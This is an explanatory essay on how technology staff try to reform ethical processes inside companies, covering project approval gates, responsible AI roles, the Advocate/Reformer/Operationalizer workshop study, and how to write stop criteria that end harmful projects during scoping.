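# How staff reform ethical processes inside technology organisations: project approval, release standards and access to design methods

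## How technology projects are approved, and who does ethics work on them

Technology companies decide what to build through ordinary business procedures. Someone proposes a product, a team works out what it should do, managers approve a budget, engineers build and test it, and someone approves the launch. Staff who reform ethical processes try to change these procedures from the inside, so that the company turns down some projects at the start, holds a product back until it meets a standard, or lets more of its people use design methods that show whom a product affects. A practitioner is someone who builds technology for a living, and one who attempts this kind of change is called a Reformer.

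Most of the research concerns artificial intelligence, where companies use "responsible AI" to mean work on the fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and other ethical qualities of their systems. An AI product is therefore the natural example of how a project normally runs and where someone with an ethical objection could still influence it.

### One product, from proposal to launch

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe such a project from the inside, because one of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist in the organisation that ran it. The company, given the pseudonym CarCorp, collected details from people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold those details to car dealers as "leads".

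A project manager proposed using data science to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep paying for them. In many companies this would be the job of a product manager, who decides what a product should do and for whom, and coordinates the people building it. At this point there is only an aim, so a colleague who thinks the company shouldn't be ranking people in financial trouble at all can say so before anyone has spent much, provided they hear about the proposal.

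The next stage is project scoping, in which a team decides what problem the project will solve, with what data and for whom. The data scientist does much of this work, turning a business aim into something a statistical model can predict. At CarCorp, the business staff first agreed that a "good lead" was someone a given dealer would finance. Predicting that required records of dealers' past decisions, but few dealers shared them. The team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Market analysis and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting a loan, so a "good lead" came to mean someone with a score above 500.

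A project manager, a business analyst, a data scientist and the director of data science each contributed part of that definition, mostly in response to whatever data they could get. Passi and Barocas found that teams rarely consider ethics explicitly when they settle such questions, although the choice of what to predict can decide whether the result is fair. In their policing example, a model that uses arrests as a stand-in for crime learns the racial bias in who gets arrested, and testing it against more arrest records won't reveal the error. Someone who notices such a problem during scoping can still get the team to predict something else, use different data or drop the idea. CarCorp did eventually halt its project, but for lack of progress, as the model did barely better than a coin flip near the 500 mark.

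If the model had worked, the team would have needed money and staff, and so would have reached a gate, a point at which a project needs approval to continue. The term comes from Stage-Gate, a method for managing new products. About 75% of US product developers used some form of it, according to *The Stage-Gate® Product Innovation System*, a reference chapter on the method. At each gate, senior managers choose one of four outcomes: go, kill, hold or recycle (send the work back). Stage-Gate, the company behind the method, lists six criteria for these decisions, and none of them is ethical. They are strategic fit, competitive advantage, market attractiveness, technical feasibility, fit with the company's existing strengths, and financial reward against risk.

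A newer scheme, written specifically for AI, does make room for ethics, though in a particular way. Provost and Ipeirotis (2026), in *AI Strategy*, set out a method that they used to help choose AI projects at Compass, a US property brokerage. Raters give each proposal a coarse grade, from low to very high, on three things, which combine like this:

$$\text{expected return on investment} \propto \frac{\text{value if successful} \times \text{likelihood of success}}{\text{investment required}}$$

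Fairness and privacy can affect a project's grades in two ways. Safeguards and legal review raise the investment required, and a product that raises fairness or privacy concerns may fail to win customers or regulatory approval, which lowers its likelihood of success. The second effect can be decisive because likelihood depends on four separate certainties (that people will accept the product, that engineers can build it, that the data exist, and that the model can be accurate enough), and the weakest of the four caps the overall grade. But CarCorp's customers are the dealers, so if the score treats some loan seekers unfairly and neither the dealers nor a regulator objects, the grade does not change. Executives may weigh other things besides the grades, as Provost and Ipeirotis expect them to, but the outcome then depends on who takes part in the decision.

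Most of the 15 practitioners in *Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) said they had no part in deciding which new products their employer makes, though they had a say in incremental improvements to existing ones. The few who did help to choose products said that board members or investors often overrode the result. The participants, who included designers, data scientists, engineers and product managers, also worked in four teams to rate six ideas for AI products in education at a fictional company. Although the invitation did not mention ethics, all four teams judged two of the ideas, a system for grading teachers and one for watching students during exams, to be high in risk and low in benefit, and harm to teachers and students was a major part of their reasoning. Because participants had no real budgets or bosses to consider, the exercise shows that practitioners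 will raise such concerns when asked, but it shows little about whether they would prevail.

Once a project is approved, the data scientist trains the model, engineers write the software that runs it, and designers work out what users will see and study how they respond. The product manager sets priorities, and the team makes day-to-day decisions within them. People in these jobs tend to notice different problems. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, spoke to 23 practitioners and heard that technical staff judge fairness by a model's outputs, while designers and product managers know more about what worries customers but struggle to turn that knowledge into a test. An objection at this stage can still change the training data, the balance between kinds of error, or the wording on a screen.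 Changing what the model predicts would mean going back to scoping, and perhaps asking for approval again.

Testing comes next, and NIST, the US government's standards institute, recommends as best practice that different people build and verify a model. Testers can show that a model makes more mistakes about one group than another, and the team can then retrain it, restrict its use or delay its release, but testers are poorly placed to argue that the product had the wrong aim. Jung and colleagues point to a growing body of research in which repairing an ethical fault after training and release often proved infeasible or impossible.

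Someone then has to approve the launch. Depending on the company, this may be the product manager, an executive, or either of them with the consent of legal and privacy staff. At one large company in the study by Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, every team had to complete a ten-question privacy assessment before releasing an AI feature. After management had rejected their separate fairness checklist several times, a data scientist there got fairness questions added to the privacy assessment, so teams had to answer them. The data scientist reported growing interest from other teams, which does not show that the company altered or withheld any product.

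At launch, an objector can still ask for a delay, a condition or a cancellation and can cite test results, but the company has already paid for the product. A month into scoping, stopping would cost the company little, but there is hardly any evidence that the product will do harm. Any reform of the approval process has to deal with this trade-off, whichever stage it concerns.

### Accountability, authority and power

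The question "Who decides?" covers three separate matters, which are accountability, authority and power. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives the standard definition of accountability, in which a person has to explain their conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge them, and they may face consequences. Authority is the recognised right to make or block a decision. Power is the ability to get a decision made or blocked, with or without that right.

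Suppose CarCorp's score is ready, but company rules require the approval of a responsible AI lead, who finds it unfair and refuses. The lead has authority. The product manager is accountable, because they have to explain the missed deadline to the executives and would also have to explain a scandal. The head of sales, who has promised the tool to CarCorp's biggest dealer by Monday, has no formal say in launches but has the power to get the product shipped with one phone call to the chief executive.

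The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) draw a similar distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, between the right to decide (formal authority) and effective control over decisions (real authority). On paper, the people at the top of a company should have both. NIST's *Appendix A*, which lists who does what on an AI project, assigns governance and oversight to management, senior leadership and the board, who are legally responsible for the organisation as a whole. But they rarely see the scoping discussion in which staff define a good lead as someone with a credit score above 500.

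### From volunteers to specialists

The responsible AI lead in that example has a fairly new kind of job. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people doing responsible AI work at 19 organisations in late 2019. Of these, 14 worked on it alone rather than in a team, and 11 did it as volunteers, outside their official job. Most commonly, their organisations acted only when the press or a regulator pushed them.

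*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, is the fullest account of what has happened since. It was published in August 2026 and led by the same researcher as the 2023 fairness study. The team began with 45 papers they already knew, then searched the main computer science databases by keyword, looked through databases in other fields, and followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers. The review covers peer-reviewed papers, published between 2018 and August 2025, that report research with people who work on AI in industry. This excludes papers that only present a tool and studies confined to government or academic developers.

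Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Surveys and workshops were less common, with 28 papers using surveys and 26 using workshops, and some papers combined methods. Two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn how people experience a process and what they believe gets in their way, but a poor way to learn whether a new form or committee changed what a company released, since that takes a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The coverage is also uneven. Only nine papers included participants from Asia, and most of the 161 papers examine older predictive systems rather than generative AI. Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as examples of companies that researchers still need to study.

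Within those limits, the review describes ethics work becoming more formal. In studies from before 2023, it was mostly improvised by individuals who cared about it. Developers found bias by accident or discussed it in casual conversation, and many teams had never tested for fairness. Later studies describe engineers, designers, policy analysts and ethics specialists whose job descriptions include responsible AI, along with in-house testing procedures, mandatory checklists and oversight committees. For some staff, documenting how a model performs now counts towards their performance targets.

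Part of this shift could come from researchers interviewing different people. Someone looking for interviewees in 2024 would find many more job titles containing the word "responsible" than someone looking in 2019, and so would hear more about formal procedures. Emmanuelle Vaast avoided this problem in one of the reviewed studies by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They too perceived a broad move towards taking AI ethics seriously. This is better evidence of growing awareness than of growth in formal procedures, but the two plausibly go together.

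More than 120 of the 161 papers, about three-quarters, report that companies often give ethics work lower priority than other AI development. This has changed little, as Deng and colleagues found it in papers from both 2019 and 2025. Responsible AI teams are short of staff. They often have to fit their testing into timetables set by model developers and product teams, which leaves time only for a superficial check, and leadership resists when their work would cost money or delay a launch. Startups do worse than large companies.

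The figure counts papers that mention the problem, not how often companies overrule ethical concerns. The interviewees may also be unrepresentative, because people who choose to work on fairness are more likely than most to feel that their employer neglects it. All 23 participants in the 2023 fairness study had already worked on the subject. Executives, who might describe the same decisions as reasonable trade-offs, appear in far fewer studies. Still, the complaint recurs across six years, many countries and a wide range of jobs, so selection bias is unlikely to explain all of it.

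These two findings are compatible, because creating a specialist role gives somebody the job of finding ethical problems but doesn't by itself give them a say over the budget, timetable or launch. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork without changing its products. They urge companies to give responsible AI staff explicit decision authority and a way to escalate concerns. Review boards might provide both, but they remain fairly rare and often lack clear authority themselves.

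A specialist CarCorp hired to test its loan score might well find that the launch plan allows a week for testing. The specialist could work harder within that week. But to get a month for this product and later ones, they would have to get the company to change how it schedules launches, and the people who control the schedule have their own reasons for keeping it as it is.

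## Reformers and other roles: the workshop study of ethics action plans

If the CarCorp specialist tried to change how the company schedules its launches, they would be a Reformer, as *Building an Ethics-Focused Action Plan* (Gray, Obi and colleagues, 2024) uses the word. The term comes from workshops in which people who built technology, or were training to, each planned what to do about an ethical problem they had faced at work.

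### What happened in the workshops

Gray and colleagues ran six online workshops with 26 participants. Thirteen were practitioners with at least a year's experience, and thirteen were students who had done an internship or other work in industry. The two groups attended separate sessions. *Practitioner Trajectories of Engagement with Ethics-Focused Method Creation* (Gray, Obi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier draft of the same study, lists everyone's job or field. Nineteen were in user experience (UX), which covers how people use and understand a product, and four in product management. Only three had technical jobs: a data scientist, a data engineer and a software engineer.

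Each session lasted three hours. Participants began by writing down dilemmas they had faced and things they wished they could do at work but couldn't, and then chose one problem to focus on. They then had ten minutes in a "shop" of 73 building blocks, which the researchers had made by cutting up seven existing ethics methods (11 in the earlier draft). One method was the Ethical Contract, a template by Jet Gispen in which a team defines a project's ethical themes, divides up the responsibilities, agrees on three objectives and signs the result. In the shop, a participant could take only the division of responsibilities, for example.

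Participants then had half an hour to build an action plan, a diagram of what they would do about their problem. They could combine the blocks with methods of their own, icons for people such as a product manager or chief executive, and linking verbs such as "encourage". They spent another 25 minutes testing the plan on a different situation with a new partner and revising it, then showed it to the group.

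The researchers transcribed the recordings and laid out each participant's problem, chosen blocks, first plan and revised plan side by side. The analysts, most of them undergraduates with some experience of such research, labelled this material independently. They then compared labels, looked for cases that didn't fit, and settled on three roles participants took and three "process moves" they made.

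Gray and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis depends heavily on the analysts' judgement. They don't count how many participants took each role. The earlier draft described the Reformer role as equally common among practitioners and students, but the published paper omits this claim. The study is therefore useful for seeing what a Reformer's plan looks like, but it gives little basis for estimating how many Reformers there are.

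### Advocates, Reformers and Operationalizers

An Advocate tries to make colleagues share an ethical concern. One UX research lead planned to make the case for research into what users need to colleagues who didn't support it. A Reformer recognises that others in the organisation don't share their view of what is ethical, and tries to change its processes. One data scientist wanted a condition that would stop a project once someone found it harmful. An Operationalizer turns one narrow part of their own work into an ethical task without asking what causes the problem or what follows from it.

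Advocates and Reformers differ in how they affect colleagues who remain unconvinced. Suppose a designer at CarCorp gives a lunchtime talk about what a low score does to people looking for a loan. This is advocacy, and it works only on the colleagues it persuades. As a Reformer, the designer might instead get the company to require every project proposal to cover what will happen to people with low scores. Even a manager who thinks the question is a waste of time would then have to answer it.

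People take on these roles temporarily. Reformers often switched to advocacy and back, probably because someone usually has to persuade a few colleagues before a process can change. One student first wanted to raise awareness of transparency towards users, but while building the plan moved on to defining who in the organisation was responsible for what.

Alex, the software engineer, is the clearest Operationalizer (the names in these cases are from the earlier draft). He had trouble thinking of an ethical dilemma at first, but then listed known bugs that hadn't surfaced yet, pay differences between colleagues, uneven contributions within his team, and payroll software he considered unethical. He chose the bugs. He wanted the code to be perfect, and he planned to work out what had broken, whom it affected and who had written and reviewed the code, then fix it and share the lessons with the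 rest of the organisation.

Bugs can be an ethical matter, since a fault in payroll software can leave someone unable to pay their rent. But Alex seemed to blame bugs on a lack of effort, without asking whether something else, such as a tight deadline, might be causing them. His plan included a step for identifying who was affected, but he didn't examine how the fault affected them. Fixing bugs also doesn't help when the software's aim is wrong. CarCorp's engineers could have implemented the 500-point cutoff flawlessly without making it any fairer. Gray and colleagues worry that partial plans like this can give practitioners a false sense that they have dealt with the ethical issues.

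Alex is also hard to classify, because his plan would have changed a process, which makes him a Reformer if the term covers anyone who tries to do that. "Advocate" and "Reformer" describe what someone wants to change, whereas "Operationalizer" describes how little they have asked about the problem, so one person can be both a Reformer and an Operationalizer. Gray and colleagues classify Alex only as an Operationalizer, which seems right for their purposes, because he proposed a better way to handle bugs and nothing in his plan would have led anyone to reconsider what the software was for.

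### Why Reformers narrowed their plans

The three process moves are ways participants changed their plans as they worked. Refining means narrowing a plan while keeping the same idea of success. For example, a UX designer narrowed a plan for team meetings to one for working alone, expecting that a team discussion of ethics would get heated and settle nothing. Expanding means adding people, issues or uses, and it can change what counts as success. A product management student started with product review meetings and ended up wanting to change how the whole organisation communicates.

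Diverging means changing direction and adopting a new idea of success. One student arrived wanting to create advertisements that didn't manipulate people, decided this was too abstract, and switched to resolving conflicts within design teams. The new goal was easier to act on but no longer addressed manipulation.

Reformers tended to refine their plans. Gray and colleagues think this is probably because Reformers were trying to work within what was already possible at their workplace. That is plausible, because a Reformer needs other people's agreement, and each extra team a plan covers adds people who can say no. The student interested in transparency shifted focus from the whole organisation to one team, assuming the effects would spread. They might, but only if other teams have some reason to copy the change.

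Another possible explanation is that half an hour is too short to plan the reform of a company. There were also exceptions to the pattern. One product manager reached organisational reform by diverging from a plan about individual work, and a UX researcher in the same session kept expanding.

Sarah is the best example of how far narrowing can go. She was an undergraduate who had recently finished a three-month internship as a UX designer, and she wanted her colleagues to take accessibility for disabled people seriously. In the published account, she began as an Advocate, realised that she would make more progress in an open-minded team, briefly explored how to build one (a Reformer's task), and then returned to advocacy.

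Gray and colleagues' earlier draft adds that, during her internship, Sarah had seen the most dominant people take over meetings, so her first plan included changing how people across the company communicated. When she tested it on company-wide meetings, she realised that few people would say what they thought with 200 others on the call. She narrowed the plan to particular conversations that she had more control over.

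A Reformer can work on a smaller scale without becoming an Advocate. For example, a rule that everyone in a team of six speaks once before anyone speaks twice changes the team's process, and it restrains the dominant speaker whether or not they like it. Sarah instead retreated to raising the subject with particular people, which left the outcome up to them. Her internship was also over, so she was planning for a workplace she had already left.

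The UX researcher who kept expanding wanted people to "design collaboratively" and to rethink the principles behind their work. The researcher considered barriers including design accountability and the power dynamics of the business. Gray and colleagues don't explain what the researcher meant by these, but they reproduce a plan that uses the same phrases and is probably by the same person.

Its author's research had pointed to changes in another team's product, but that team couldn't prioritise them. The author also worried that the company was pushing customers towards its app when some preferred the website or had accessibility needs, and making sign-up so quick that policyholders might not understand what they had agreed to. If this is the same person, the accountability problem is fairly concrete, because one team knew what was wrong and a different team controlled the schedule.

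The plan aimed to get these problems onto the roadmap, the list of what a product team will build next, which would be a reform. But its methods were brainstorming sessions and appeals to the organisation's values, which are advocacy. The researcher had seen the obstacles far more clearly than Alex had, but the other team could still have attended every session, agreed with everything, and left its roadmap unchanged.

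### Whistleblowers, ethics officers and people who refuse

A whistleblower discloses wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, often a regulator or a journalist. A Reformer wants to change how the organisation works from now on, and may never disclose anything. *Identity Claims that Underlie Ethical Awareness and Action* (Chivukula, Hasib and colleagues, 2021) reports an interview with a software engineer who falls between the two. He told his vice-president that the company should stop a release and explained what threats it would create. That made him a whistleblower under some definitions, which include reports to senior managers. But he was trying to stop only one release. If he had asked for a check for such threats before every release, he would have been a Reformer as well.

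Unlike other Reformers, an ethics officer is assigned to work on ethics. That work may not involve any reform, because an officer can spend years applying a checklist that somebody else wrote. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), which draws on interviews with members of companies' AI ethics teams, treats getting a practice adopted as a separate achievement from changing the product, and examines how product teams help or block product changes.

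The data scientist who wanted a way to stop harmful projects, called Praveen in the earlier draft, is the borderline case. His colleagues saw him as the "de facto fairness and ethics expert in the room", which made him uncomfortable. Their view gave him some of an ethics officer's standing, though he had not been appointed as one. Senior managers had still overridden his team's decision without explaining why.

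Someone who refuses a task withdraws their own work, and the project usually carries on with somebody else. A freelance designer told Chivukula and colleagues that if a project felt ethically wrong, she would discuss it respectfully with her team or supervisor, who would let her step back. This is close to reform because it relies on an understanding with the people in charge rather than on defiance, but it is still refusal as long as the understanding applies only to her. An employer would have changed a process if it gave everyone the right to step back, or if it changed a rule because a group of staff all refused the same task.

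### What practitioners had said about themselves

These examples come from a study of what the researchers call identity claims, meaning the ways in which people present who they are at work. Chivukula and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners in the US, the UK and India for 60 to 90 minutes each. The interviewees ranged from a UX generalist with two years' experience to a chief executive with more than 20. The researchers found eight claims:

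- **Learner:** I don't know enough yet and need to improve.
- **Educator:** I share what I know with others.
- **Translator:** I apply what I have learned to my everyday work.
- **Member of my profession:** I represent my profession's beliefs and values.
- **Responsible person:** I consider the present and future effects of my work.
- **Activist or advocate:** I question how things are and try to change them.
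- **Policy follower:** I follow the relevant rules, which define what I am able to do.
- **Deliberative person:** I think carefully about which sources and structures to trust or act on.

Some of these claims are close to the later roles. One designer gave a lunchtime presentation on data privacy because she wanted colleagues to start thinking about it in their own work. She counts as an educator here and would count as an Advocate in the workshop study. The activist claim covers both changing colleagues' minds and changing how the company operates, which Gray and colleagues separate into the roles of Advocate and Reformer. The workshop team started its analysis of roles from the eight claims, and several researchers worked on both studies, so the later roles don't independently confirm the earlier work.

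Chivukula and colleagues also describe how one claim can lead to another. A sense of responsibility could turn someone into an activist even on problems outside their job. One UX designer pressed his manager about a weakness that put users' data at risk, although it had nothing to do with design. What people could do also depended on their seniority. A chief technology officer could have her employees draw up the company's values together, while a more junior designer had to deliver what managers asked for and keep a record of her ideas for later.

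Following policy could limit people, because some felt unable to raise a concern that no guideline covered. But it could also help them. A developer said that colleagues questioned his authority when he asked for longer passwords, but that it was different when he could point to a guideline requiring them. This is a good argument for reform over advocacy, since a junior employee who can cite a rule doesn't need to persuade colleagues every time.

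The interviews have an advantage over the workshops because they cover what people say they actually did. Five of the 12 interviewees had quit a job where their efforts to change things met more obstacles than support. Twelve people are too few to show much about how often this happens in the industry, but nobody had to face that outcome in a workshop. Gray and colleagues included students partly to see what support they would want without having to consider the realities of long-term employment. That is reasonable to study, but it means half of the plans came from people with less reason to worry about annoying a manager.

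### Whether anyone used the plans

Gray and colleagues did not study whether participants used their plans at work. Many participants described feeling more able to change things, but they said this during a session run by friendly facilitators, and they had volunteered to spend three hours on ethics. Gray and colleagues also found that people in UX or product management made workable plans more easily than those in technical jobs, while years of experience made little difference. Only three participants, including Praveen, had technical jobs, so the difference between jobs could easily be due to who happened to sign up.

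The project's other accounts of the workshops don't report whether participants used their plans either. *Co-designing Ethical Supports for Technology Practitioners*, by Li, Obi and colleagues, says only that participants received their plans at the end so that they could use them. The UX Pedagogy and Practice Lab's *Workshop Introduction*, a do-it-yourself version for teams, ends by inviting people to try their plans at work.

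In *Envisioning transformation structures to support ethical mediation practices*, Chivukula and Gray (2024) went on to analyse 39 plans from eight workshops. The number of practitioners was still 13, while the number of students had risen to 26. They studied the structure of the diagrams, not what became of the plans. Some plans ran in a straight line from a list of possible harms to an ethical design, as if the result were inevitable. Others put the chief executive at the top and showed good values passing down to everyone else. Others were lists of values and methods that didn't specify who would do what. Any of these plans could contain good ideas and still stall early on at work, because it included no way to get a reluctant manager to agree.

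*Making Transparency Advocates* (2024) followed its participants further, after workshops that taught them to argue for more openness about algorithms. Three participants said that they talked about the subject with colleagues more often, and another raised it at an organisation-wide meeting on AI strategy within days. The only reform came from a manager, who changed a workflow that they had the authority to change without asking anyone. These reports cover a few people and don't show what they would have done without the workshops, but they do establish that a workshop can be followed by action at work.

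Follow-up on whether teams carry out their ethics action plans is still patchy. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (2026) covers 70 workshops in which teams set themselves ethical objectives. The facilitators checked on progress where they could, but they didn't collect the answers systematically.

At the company in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), the researchers took the ideas from a workshop to the chief technology officer and worked out a 12-month schedule. They then entered the tasks in the software the company's developers already used to track their work. The tasks included setting up a system to monitor the company's AI and checking whether it told users when they were dealing with AI. Gray and colleagues' participants had come as individuals, without their managers, so each would have had to arrange a similar meeting alone.

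## Stop criteria: conditions that end a project at the scoping stage

Praveen, a data scientist whose colleagues treated him as their ethics expert, wanted the people who approve projects to adopt a stop criterion, a condition agreed in advance that ends or suspends any project that meets it. Companies already end projects that cost too much or don't work, and he wanted his company to also end projects that would hurt people, preferably before anyone had built anything.

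### Praveen's plan

Gray and colleagues give the fullest account of Praveen's case in the earlier draft of their study. He had eight years' experience and worked for a company that sold to businesses that served consumers. He began by listing what had troubled him at work. His company tracked employees' behaviour to measure productivity. He hadn't found a way to balance fair lending against a bank's profits, or to protect privacy when working with data on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

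He chose to work on stopping projects because of an idea from AI ethics that some technology shouldn't be designed, built or deployed at all. He said the company should stop a project if it is inherently harmful or turns out to be harmful once designed. He wanted everyone with a stake in a project to agree on "no-go" conditions before it started. He also wanted fairness and privacy conditions for launch, which is a separate reform because it applies to a finished product.

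His plan had three parallel parts. In one, the chief executive, clients and others who approve projects would have to consider how a harmful project could damage the organisation. In another, his own team would imagine ways the product could hurt people (he called these "hypothetical doomsday cases"), agree on the project's ethical objectives, write them down and sign them. The third dealt with the side effects of computing itself, such as the environmental damage from training a model.

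None of this would quite have stopped a project. The chief executive could go through the exercise, agree that the project was risky and approve it anyway. The signed objectives come closer, but an objective like "respect privacy" doesn't specify when to end a project. After finishing his first draft, Praveen worried about whether it would be practical on a real project, and Gray and colleagues note that it combined several reforms he didn't fully control.

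Praveen then tested the plan on a project he had once worked on, about whether a company could use employee records to promote DEI. The records were sensitive, so any benefit to the organisation came with some loss of employee privacy. The original plan had the team imagine news headlines about a project, but for this project he used internal emails instead. In one, senior managers were happy that the company had improved retention of Black and Hispanic men by 25%. In another, somebody complained that the analysis had leaked people's private information.

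Praveen thought the plan transferred well, and the emails help people see both sides. But both emails could be true of the same project, so the team would still have to decide how much risk of a leak was too much. That would be easier before anyone had become attached to the 25%.

### The parts of a usable criterion

Take the project at the top of Praveen's list, software that tracks employees to measure their productivity. A team could easily agree on this condition:

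> The project will stop if it causes unacceptable harm to employees or violates their privacy.

The project's sponsor (the manager who wants it) would sign this, and so would its fiercest critic, because each of them can decide later what "unacceptable" means. A usable version takes longer to write:

A project stops if it would show managers a score, ranking or alert about an identifiable employee, or if it would collect the content of private messages. A list of data fields, a sample screen or a manager's written request is enough evidence. Anyone on the team, and any employee whose data the project uses, may invoke this rule by writing to the privacy lead, and the team stops collecting data that day. The sponsor then has ten working days to show that the rule does not apply. Only the chief operating officer may overrule the stop, and only if they did not approve the project. They must give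 their reasons in a note the whole team can read. The project may restart if a new proposal removes the feature that triggered the stop and is reviewed by someone who did not approve the original.

The stop rule has five parts: a trigger, the evidence required, who may invoke the rule, who may overrule it and on what record, and how the project can restart. The trigger concerns data and screens because a team can describe these during scoping, while harm to employees would show up only once the software was in use. The standard of evidence is low for the same reason, since the rule could hardly ever apply before launch if the critic had to prove that the tool would get someone unfairly dismissed.

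Letting anyone invoke the rule departs from normal practice. In *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, the outline of a conference session, Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) observe that an engineer may flag a project as unacceptable but typically gets no say in whether it goes ahead. Under the rule above, a junior engineer would have the authority to pause the project, but not to decide the outcome of the discussion that follows. They might still be afraid to use that authority.

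The person who can overrule a stop shouldn't be the person who approved the project, because people find it hard to judge their own decisions. A written note explaining why a stop was overruled won't prevent a bad decision, but it lets a board or regulator ask about the decision later. It would also have given Praveen's team the explanation they never got when senior managers overruled them.

Organisations need a rule for restarting stopped projects because these projects often come back. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why organisations abandon AI systems and had to exclude many apparent examples because the system had returned in some form. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe but carried on in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software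 for screening job applicants and kept the rest.

HireVue's change might satisfy a critic who objected to facial analysis. *Cutting Your Losses*, an article on how organisations get out of failing projects, counts both redirecting and abandoning a project as ways of reducing commitment to it. A good restart rule allows a redirected project but not the same project under a new name. Several practitioners told Chappidi and Singh that their organisations would probably revisit abandoned projects if, for example, they had "more time". That is a good reason to restart a project that ran out of time, but not one that was stopped because of an objection to its purpose.

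### Why agree the conditions in advance

Someone could accept all this and still ask why a company shouldn't just decide when a problem comes up. The argument for deciding earlier goes like this:

1. Evidence that a project is harmful usually arrives after the company has spent money on it.
2. People who have committed themselves to a project tend to keep backing it when the evidence turns against it.
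3. Before the project starts, the same people have less to defend, so they will accept stricter conditions.
4. Once they have accepted a condition, they will find it harder to continue a project that meets it.
5. A company that agrees its conditions in advance will therefore stop more harmful projects.

The claim about late evidence is plausible, but some problems are visible early and teams continue anyway. Four practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey had trouble obtaining ground truth, the reliable examples of correct answers that a model learns from. Two of their projects ended while the team was still defining the problem or collecting data, and the other two got as far as training a model.

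Escalation of commitment is the tendency to keep backing a failing project. Much of the research behind the advice on managing it used students in controlled settings, so Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) tested two standard recommendations in a working organisation. They found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone other than the original decision-maker, but no support for reducing the risk of project failure as a way to limit escalation. The first finding is some evidence for the rule about who may overrule a stop, but it comes from one study that wasn't about ethics.

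Escalation isn't inevitable either. Passi and Barocas describe a project at CarCorp whose model was performing badly. The team considered buying more data from Experian, a credit bureau, but decided against it because nobody could tell whether the data would help without buying it first. The company halted the project two months later.

A bigger gap in the argument is that research on escalation concerns projects that are failing by the organisation's own standards, while a harmful project may be doing very well by them. If managers love the monitoring tool and customers want to buy it, the sponsor who keeps going isn't persisting with a failing investment. An agreement made in advance can still help, because colleagues can hold the sponsor to it, but they now have to overcome the sponsor's interests as well as the sponsor's reluctance to admit a mistake.

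Even if people accept stricter conditions at the start, they may not keep to them. A sponsor who is sure the project will never collect private messages gives up nothing by agreeing not to, so the condition is easy to get. But the sponsor may feel free to drop it once the project has a reason to collect them.

The Stage-Gate method is a useful precedent because "kill" is an ordinary outcome at its gates, and nobody needs to accuse a colleague of wrongdoing to end a project. A Reformer could try to add an ethical condition to the method's criteria instead of asking for a new committee. To work as a stop criterion, the condition would have to end the project before anyone scores it, unless someone with the authority to overrule it is willing to put their reasons in writing. If it were only one of the graded items, a big enough expected profit could make up for a privacy problem, as it can in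 the scoring scheme used at Compass.

The case for agreeing stop conditions early is reasonable but unproven. Its least certain claim is that people will find it harder to break an agreement than to make a fresh decision. That probably depends on whether anyone senior wants to enforce the agreement.

### How defining the problem settles ethical questions

A sponsor could try to avoid the rule on monitoring by calling the project "workload planning". They might not intend to mislead anyone, because a project can keep its original stated aim even though it has changed a great deal by the time the model is finished.

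CarCorp always aimed to improve the quality of the leads it sold to car dealers, but Passi and Barocas show that this aim covered two quite different projects. In the original version, a model would match each borrower with the dealer most likely to finance them, and most borrowers would have had some chance of reaching a dealer. In the later version, borrowers with credit scores below 500 might never reach a dealer, even if some dealers had financed similar borrowers before.

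Passi and Barocas argue that whether matching is fairer than the cutoff depends on what you care about. Matching gives borrowers more chances of a loan, but it learns from dealers' past decisions, so it would repeat any prejudice in them. The cutoff might lead dealers to consider people they would previously have ignored. The team didn't debate any of this, and a shortage of data determined who would be left out.

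Even a smaller technical choice can matter. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes research on models that choose which taxpayers to audit. A model can predict how much tax someone has misreported, or only whether the amount exceeds a threshold. Both approaches are meant to find people who haven't paid what they owed, but switching between them greatly changed who was selected.

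A trigger based on a project's stated aim would therefore miss much of what matters. A better trigger at CarCorp would be "the project stops if some borrowers will never reach any dealer". It would have allowed most forms of matching but ruled out the cutoff, whatever anyone called the project. The team would also have to recheck this condition whenever they changed what the model predicted, since the cutoff appeared only after work had begun.

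Changing what the software predicts may also be a good alternative to ending the project. Passi and Barocas give the example of an employer who wants software to find "good" employees and defines them as those with the highest predicted sales. Another definition might serve the business just as well while excluding fewer people from a disadvantaged group. The project could then stop only until the team found that definition.

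### Harms nobody listed

Stop criteria can only cover harms that somebody anticipated. DataKind, a nonprofit whose volunteer data scientists help other nonprofits, had to stop a project because of a problem it discovered after work had started. Afua Bruce, its chief program officer at the time, described the case in a blog post that appears to date from January 2022.

A DataKind partner organisation believed it had a clear right to use a dataset. The volunteers later found that the record of where the data came from was incomplete, so they couldn't confirm that people had agreed to let another organisation use it. They stopped developing the algorithm and asked the partner for more information. DataKind ended the project because the answers weren't good enough.

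This is close to how a stop criterion should work. The people doing the work raised the problem, the team paused, the partner had a chance to supply evidence, and the project ended when the partner couldn't. However, Bruce doesn't describe a condition agreed in advance, and credits regular ethics checks throughout a project. DataKind also probably had less money at stake than a company with a product to sell, and Bruce told the story partly to promote DataKind's way of working.

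Missing consent is a foreseeable problem, but the project seems to have gone ahead on the partner's confidence rather than on evidence. A rule that nobody may start work until the partner has shown how it collected the data might have caught the problem during scoping, before the volunteers had done anything.

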